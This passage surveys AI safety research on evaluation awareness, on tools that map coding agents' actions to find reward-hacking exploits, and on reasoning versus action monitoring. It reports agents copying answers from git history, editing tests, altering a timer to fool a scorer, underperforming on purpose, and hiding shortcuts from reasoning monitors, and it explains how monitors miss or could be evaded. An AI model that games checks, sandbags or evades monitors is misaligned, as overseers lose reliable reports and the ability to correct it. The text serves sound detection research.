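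Some of the measured differences come from the method. The identity of the model that wrote the deployment records explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked poorly for another. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both the ability to recognise tests and the tendency to do so unprompted.

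The cues that models use to recognize a test may also depend on model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found that smaller models relied on the prompt's format, while larger ones often reasoned about the context. Making a test look less like an exam might therefore not be enough to keep larger models from recognizing it.

Another approach is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model mentioned tests about as often in most safety evaluations as in normal use. This is reassuring only if the model mentions the tests it recognises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute showing that such counts can mislead. From Anthropic's Claude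 Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the share of tests the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent, while the share in which it mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This does not show whether the model recognised any particular prompt as a test. To study that, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of method for predicting the symbol from the model's internals, and none was reliable.

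Comparing behaviour directly avoids some of these difficulties. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program uses, more often in tests than in deployment. One model used type hints 7.0 per cent more often in test-like contexts than in matched deployment-like ones, even in samples where its reasoning contained no detectable mention of a test. The gap was 65.3 per cent in a smaller model, and counting mentions of a test would have missed both gaps.

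The direction of a gap is harder to predict. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models they were in an evaluation greatly reduced a bias in which their own values influenced their answers. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only slightly, but in one case increased it significantly. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that the effect of test awareness on safety-related behaviour differed in size and direction between models. An analyst who looked only for worse behaviour in unwatched runs would miss some of these changes.

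## Mapping coding agents by their actions

An analyst can map a robot or game character by its position. A coding agent, which is a language model that completes programming tasks by running commands on a computer, has no position. Its exact state is everything on the computer's disk, the running programs and the conversation so far. That state almost never recurs, so nearly every count would be one. A kernel can't spread these counts to nearby states either, because there is no natural distance between two such states.

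### Files, commands, tool calls or embeddings

The analyst has to choose a simpler description of what the agent is doing, and each choice hides something.

| What serves as the state | What a map could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| File the agent opens or edits | Unusual time in the folder of tests | What the agent did to the file |
| Command | Frequent searches through old versions of the code | The same act done with another command |
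| Type of tool call | More editing and less testing than before | Anything inside a long script |
| Embedding of each action | Groups of similar actions that nobody had named | Differences that the embedding ignores |

A map of files works well if someone already knows which files matter. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known loopholes, such as a hidden solution, to 89 programming tasks. A program can then count exactly how often an agent uses them, just as it can count entries into marked hazards in Safety Gym. But the count covers only the loopholes the designers planted.

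Tool calls can be too coarse. A map of tool types would put nearly all the time of Theodoro's script-running agent in one cell.

Commands are more specific, but their meaning depends on the task. Programmers routinely use `git log` to list past changes to their code, but in some benchmarks those changes include the answer. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case where an agent had used `git log` to find the correct repair. The model called this "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers described the exploit.

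### Pseudo-counts for screens that rarely repeat

Researchers training agents on video games had already faced the problem of states that rarely recur. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, and small changes make almost every screen new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaced the visit count with a pseudo-count computed from a density model, which gives every possible screen a probability and is trained on each screen the agent sees.

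Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, a screen seen $\hat N$ times in $\hat n$ observations would satisfy

$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}.$$

Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count,

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If one more look at a screen raises the probability the model assigns to it from 1 to 2 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.1 per cent, the model had little left to learn about that screen, and the pseudo-count is about 10. A screen the agent has never seen can still have a positive pseudo-count, because the model was trained on similar ones.

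Bellemare and colleagues gave the agent a bonus roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, so the bonus for a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 was about three times the bonus for one with a pseudo-count of 10. This greatly improved exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards.

Pseudo-counts are difficult to use for monitoring because they depend on which screens the density model treats as similar. A harmless change of background can make a screen look new, while a dangerous object only a few pixels wide hardly affects the probability. An analyst could calculate pseudo-counts for a coding agent's commands using probabilities from a language model, but would have the same problem. An edit to a file with a strange name would look new, and `git log` would look familiar no matter how the agent used it.

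### How Hodoscope draws its map

Zhong and colleagues built a tool, Hodoscope, to find actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, whether or not they are rare overall. A group might be all the runs of one model, or one model's runs on one version of a task.

A language model first summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. For example, if the agent prints lines 360 to 380 of a file, the summary should be that it read a range of lines from a source file to inspect the surrounding logic. Zhong and colleagues instruct the model to leave out file and library names, so that the same action in two projects gets nearly the same summary, and to describe failed actions as failures. They tuned these instructions on 19 harmless actions.

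An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers. Kernel density estimates would be too unreliable to use with that many coordinates, so Hodoscope first uses t-SNE, which arranges the points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay together. Large groups could dominate the arrangement, so the tool adds copies of points from smaller groups for this step and removes the copies before estimating densities.

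On the plane, Hodoscope makes a kernel density estimate $\hat f_g$ for each group *g*. With *K* groups, the density difference at a point *p* is

$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point. Each model's difference is its density minus the average of the other two, so the first model's is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27 and the second's is 0.02 − 0.17 = −0.15. Hodoscope shades the plane red where the chosen group has a positive difference and blue where it has a negative one. A reviewer clicks on points in the red areas, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

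The tool can also put a group's actions in order for review. It starts with the action that has the largest density difference, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score,

$$\text{score}(i)=w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\cdot\min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert.$$

Here *S* is the set of actions already on the list, and the weight *w* ranges from 0 to 1 and increases with the density difference. An action with a weight of 1 that is 0.2 units from one already listed scores 0.2, while an action with a weight of 0.3 that is 2 units away scores 0.6. The reviewer therefore sees a variety of unusual actions instead of many copies of one. Analysing nearly 12,000 actions cost about $35.

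### The answers left in Commit0's history

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on three collections with over 63,000 actions in total. One came from Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. When they compared 15 models, a cluster of Git operations stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark's designers had left the project's Git history in place, so the agent could find the original code and copy it.

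The maintainers removed the history and tested the models again. The scores of five models fell.

| Model | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to solving three, and each of the others solved two fewer. A drop of two tasks could be partly chance. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because the reviewers saw it copying the code and because its runtime rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds after the repair.

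The other two collections contained known exploits. ImpossibleBench gives agents tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Hodoscope compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the solvable originals. Separate clusters appeared for editing the tests, adding special cases and keeping hidden variables to satisfy the tests. The last collection came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. A model called iQuest-Coder had used `git log` to find future repairs, and those commands formed a visible cluster even though they made up only 2 per cent of its actions. Each of the three investigations took less than ten minutes of human review and required inspecting at most 12 actions.

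### How much reading the map saves

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules to identify clear exploits, then recorded how far down the review list the first match appeared. The table gives its average position over ten random halves of the data, with parts of the tool removed or replaced.

| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
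| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weighting at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope found the first exploit 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading, which did about as well as the frequency of the exploits predicts. Exploits made up 17 per cent of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0, so a random reader would expect to find one within about six actions. On ImpossibleBench they made up 1.1 per cent, or about one action in 90.

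The comparison between groups, which is the central idea, made a clear difference only on ImpossibleBench, and the position without it varied widely there, with a standard deviation of 72. On the other two collections, the exploits formed clusters dense enough to find from one group's map alone. Without density weighting, the list favours actions that lie far apart, and it did worse than random order on all three collections. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, probably because raw commands from the same project tend to cluster whatever their purpose.

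These figures assume that the reviewer knows which group to examine and recognises an exploit on sight. On Commit0, a reviewer who didn't suspect a particular group would have to read the top of 15 lists. On SWE-bench, the first 20 actions included an average of only 1.3 exploits, and a busy reviewer might overlook a single `git log`.

Once reviewers have found an exploit, they can describe it to an automated judge. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of four language-model judges. The examples helped two weaker judges but made GPT-5.4-mini worse. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the share of cheating it caught fell from 86 to 58 per cent, perhaps because the examples made it focus less on other kinds of cheating.

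### Why a red area is not a statistical test

Zhong and colleagues intend the shading as a guide to where people should look. One reason not to read more into it is that t-SNE does not preserve area. If t-SNE spreads a cluster over four times as much of the plane, each group's density there and the difference between groups both fall to a quarter. The ratio stays the same, but Hodoscope ranks actions by the difference, so two equally distinctive habits can have very different shades of red.

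Smoothing also varies between groups. Hodoscope's bandwidth shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$, where *n* is the number of actions in the group. ImpossibleBench had 26,375 actions on impossible tasks and 6,966 on the originals, so if the points in both groups are equally spread out, the first group's bumps are 23 per cent narrower. If both groups also have the same share of their actions in one very tight cluster, the narrower bumps make the first group's density at the centre up to 1.7 times as high, and the cluster looks red even though the agents behave identically.

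Actions within a run are also correlated, like successive positions of an animal, so one long run in which an agent retries the same command 50 times can create a cluster by itself. Shuffling whole runs between the groups, as with the robot checkpoints, would show how much red appears by chance. Other statistical tests can show that two collections of actions differ, but as Zhong and colleagues point out, they return a single number, which doesn't show where the collections differ.

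A more serious limitation is that comparing groups doesn't reveal a habit they all share. If all 15 models had copied from Commit0's history equally often, the density difference there would have been close to zero. Models from different companies could easily share a habit, since developers train them on similar data and tasks. The remedy is to compare them with a group that lacks the habit, such as human programmers, a trusted reference policy, or the same model on a repaired version of the benchmark. An exploit in only one or two runs may also go unnoticed because it forms no visible cluster.

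The summaries can hide exploits too. Leaving out file names helps group similar actions, but reading a hidden answer file might then have the same summary as reading ordinary code. The map also loses the order of events, because each point is a single action. An agent that reads the tests before writing its solution could produce the same points as one that reads them afterwards to diagnose a failure.

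### Detecting exploits without the agent's reasoning

Coding agents usually write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it along with their actions. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, found that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Action maps leave out the chain of thought, so it matters how much a monitor loses without it.

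Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) released *Terminal Wrench*, a collection of runs for studying specification gaming. They took 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks and told three leading models to look for ways to pass the automatic checks without doing the work. The collection contains 331 tasks with confirmed loopholes, 3,632 runs that exploited them, and 2,352 honest runs by agents that were not given this instruction. In the most common kind of exploit, the agent wrote a program that passed the tests but did nothing useful.

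GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each run was. In one version of the test, it received the agents' reasoning with explicit mentions of hacking rewritten, and in another it received only the commands and their results.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used the same collection to train a much smaller model. Their encoder turns a whole run into 128 numbers, which mark a point on a sphere. Each run has three yes-or-no labels: whether it passed, whether it cheated, and whether someone had told the agent to cheat. During training, the encoder learns to place two runs at a distance of

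$$\frac{2}{3}\times(\text{number of labels on which they differ}).$$

A run that cheated as instructed and an honest run without that instruction both passed, so they differ on two labels and should end up 4/3 apart. A simple classifier then separates cheating from honest runs by their positions. In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cheating run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

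| Monitor | Text available | AUC | Exploits caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Reasoning and actions | 0.947 | 83% |
| Same encoder | Reasoning removed for the test | 0.621 | 9% |
| Encoder trained on actions alone | Actions | 0.763 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | Rewritten reasoning and actions | 0.947 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | Actions | 0.917 | 44% |

The encoder trained on reasoning depended on it. Training a new encoder on actions alone recovered part of the lost performance, so the actions contain some evidence. The judge found much more evidence in them, perhaps because a large language model can work out what a command is for.

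The gap between 0.763 and 0.917 is probably smaller than it looks. The judge only had to distinguish cheating runs from runs by agents not told to cheat. The encoder's negative examples also included runs by agents that were told to cheat but did not produce a successful exploit, which are harder to distinguish from cheating runs. Removing these from the test raised the original encoder's AUC from 0.947 to 0.965.

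All the exploits in the collection came from agents instructed to cheat, which may make the monitors that read reasoning look better than they are. Belenky and colleagues found that 34 per cent of the rewritten runs still revealed the instruction, and removed them before training. When they repeated the judge's test, the judge gave a median suspicion of 0.94 to runs in which agents had the instruction but did not successfully cheat, and 0.05 to runs without the instruction. Some of the instructed agents may have tried to cheat and failed, but about half of such runs in the full collection were legitimate solutions. The judge apparently reacted in part to traces of the instruction, which would be absent if an agent cheated on its own initiative.

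If only 1 per cent of runs contained an exploit, the judge that reads only actions would still raise about 11 false alarms for each exploit it caught.

### What the action encoder noticed

Belenky and colleagues deleted actions one at a time to see which raised a run's score. For the encoder trained on actions, the clearest signs of cheating were commands that inspected the automatic checks, such as searches for files with "verify" in the name. The exploits this encoder missed consisted mostly of listing and reading files, as normal work does.

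For the encoder given reasoning, 54 per cent of the evidence lay in the first fifth of the run, because agents usually studied the checks before exploiting them. A map of each run's opening actions might therefore reveal more than a map of the whole run, where a long stretch of ordinary programming dilutes these early signs.

Out of 167 exploits, the encoder that read the agent's reasoning caught 143. The encoder that read its actions caught 74, only seven of which the reasoning encoder missed, and it raised 43 false alarms that the reasoning encoder did not. On this evidence, a developer who can trust the agent's reasoning gains little from adding a small action-based monitor.

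However, reasoning is easy to change. When Belenky and colleagues rewrote the reasoning of 30 detected exploits in neutral technical language and left the commands unchanged, their encoder missed seven of the exploits.

### Gaming leaves traces that underperformance may not

METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, reported a different pattern in 2025. Its dataset, MALT, contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. The runs include 103 in which a model gamed a task without being prompted to, and many in which METR had told a model to underperform deliberately or sabotage its work. The best monitors had an AUC of 0.96 for detecting gaming and 0.91 for detecting deliberate underperformance.

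Hiding the reasoning made little difference to detection of gaming, but it clearly hurt detection of underperformance. According to METR, this is because an agent that games a task usually leaves the evidence in its code, while an agent that fails on purpose may leave only a wrong answer, which looks like an honest mistake.

The result for gaming seems to conflict with Terminal Wrench, where hiding the reasoning cut the judge's catch rate from 62 to 44 per cent at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. But METR had only a few gaming runs with visible reasoning, so its comparison could easily have missed an effect of that size. The result for underperformance partly reflects how METR labelled the runs. It counted some as positive because of what the model wrote in its reasoning, for example when the model considered whether the task belonged to a category it should fail.

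A monitor can also miss visible evidence. In one run, an agent had to make a program faster and instead changed the clock, so that the scoring program measured a thousandth of the true time. The change was visible in the code, with a comment about shrinking the time the scorer measured, but the monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero.

METR suggests looking for deliberate underperformance by comparing results across tasks and evaluations, because a single run may not look suspicious. Action maps could help. If an agent stops early or skips its usual checks only on tasks about one subject, its maps for those tasks will differ from the rest. The difference could be a sign of deliberate underperformance, or the agent may just find the subject difficult.

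### When the reasoning no longer mentions the shortcut

The best argument for monitoring actions is that training can change what a model writes without making it behave better. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes evidence from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training signal acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

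Over the same run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. Anyone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the model was improving. If the 26 per cent rise means that the model took 26 per cent more shortcuts, the number of shortcuts it did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the training signal was computed without the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that training on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less.

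Developers sometimes accidentally train on a model's reasoning, which can make that reasoning misleading. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8 per cent of episodes. Reasoning can become misleading in other ways too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that, when trained with a KL penalty, learned to exploit their tasks while their reasoning described solving them properly.

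Newer models may be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. OpenAI adds that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, although most of the evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade them.

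Hodoscope's summaries describe commands and their results, so a model that stops mentioning its shortcuts but still takes them would stay in the same place on the map. Developers could treat successive checkpoints as groups and look for clusters that grow during training. This would also distinguish changes in behaviour from changes in vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues compared models and task conditions, not checkpoints, so it is unclear how early such clusters would appear.

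Action maps would lose this advantage if developers trained agents against them. An agent penalized for searching for the checks could learn to find them by listing and reading files instead. The encoder trained on actions already missed most exploits that looked like that.
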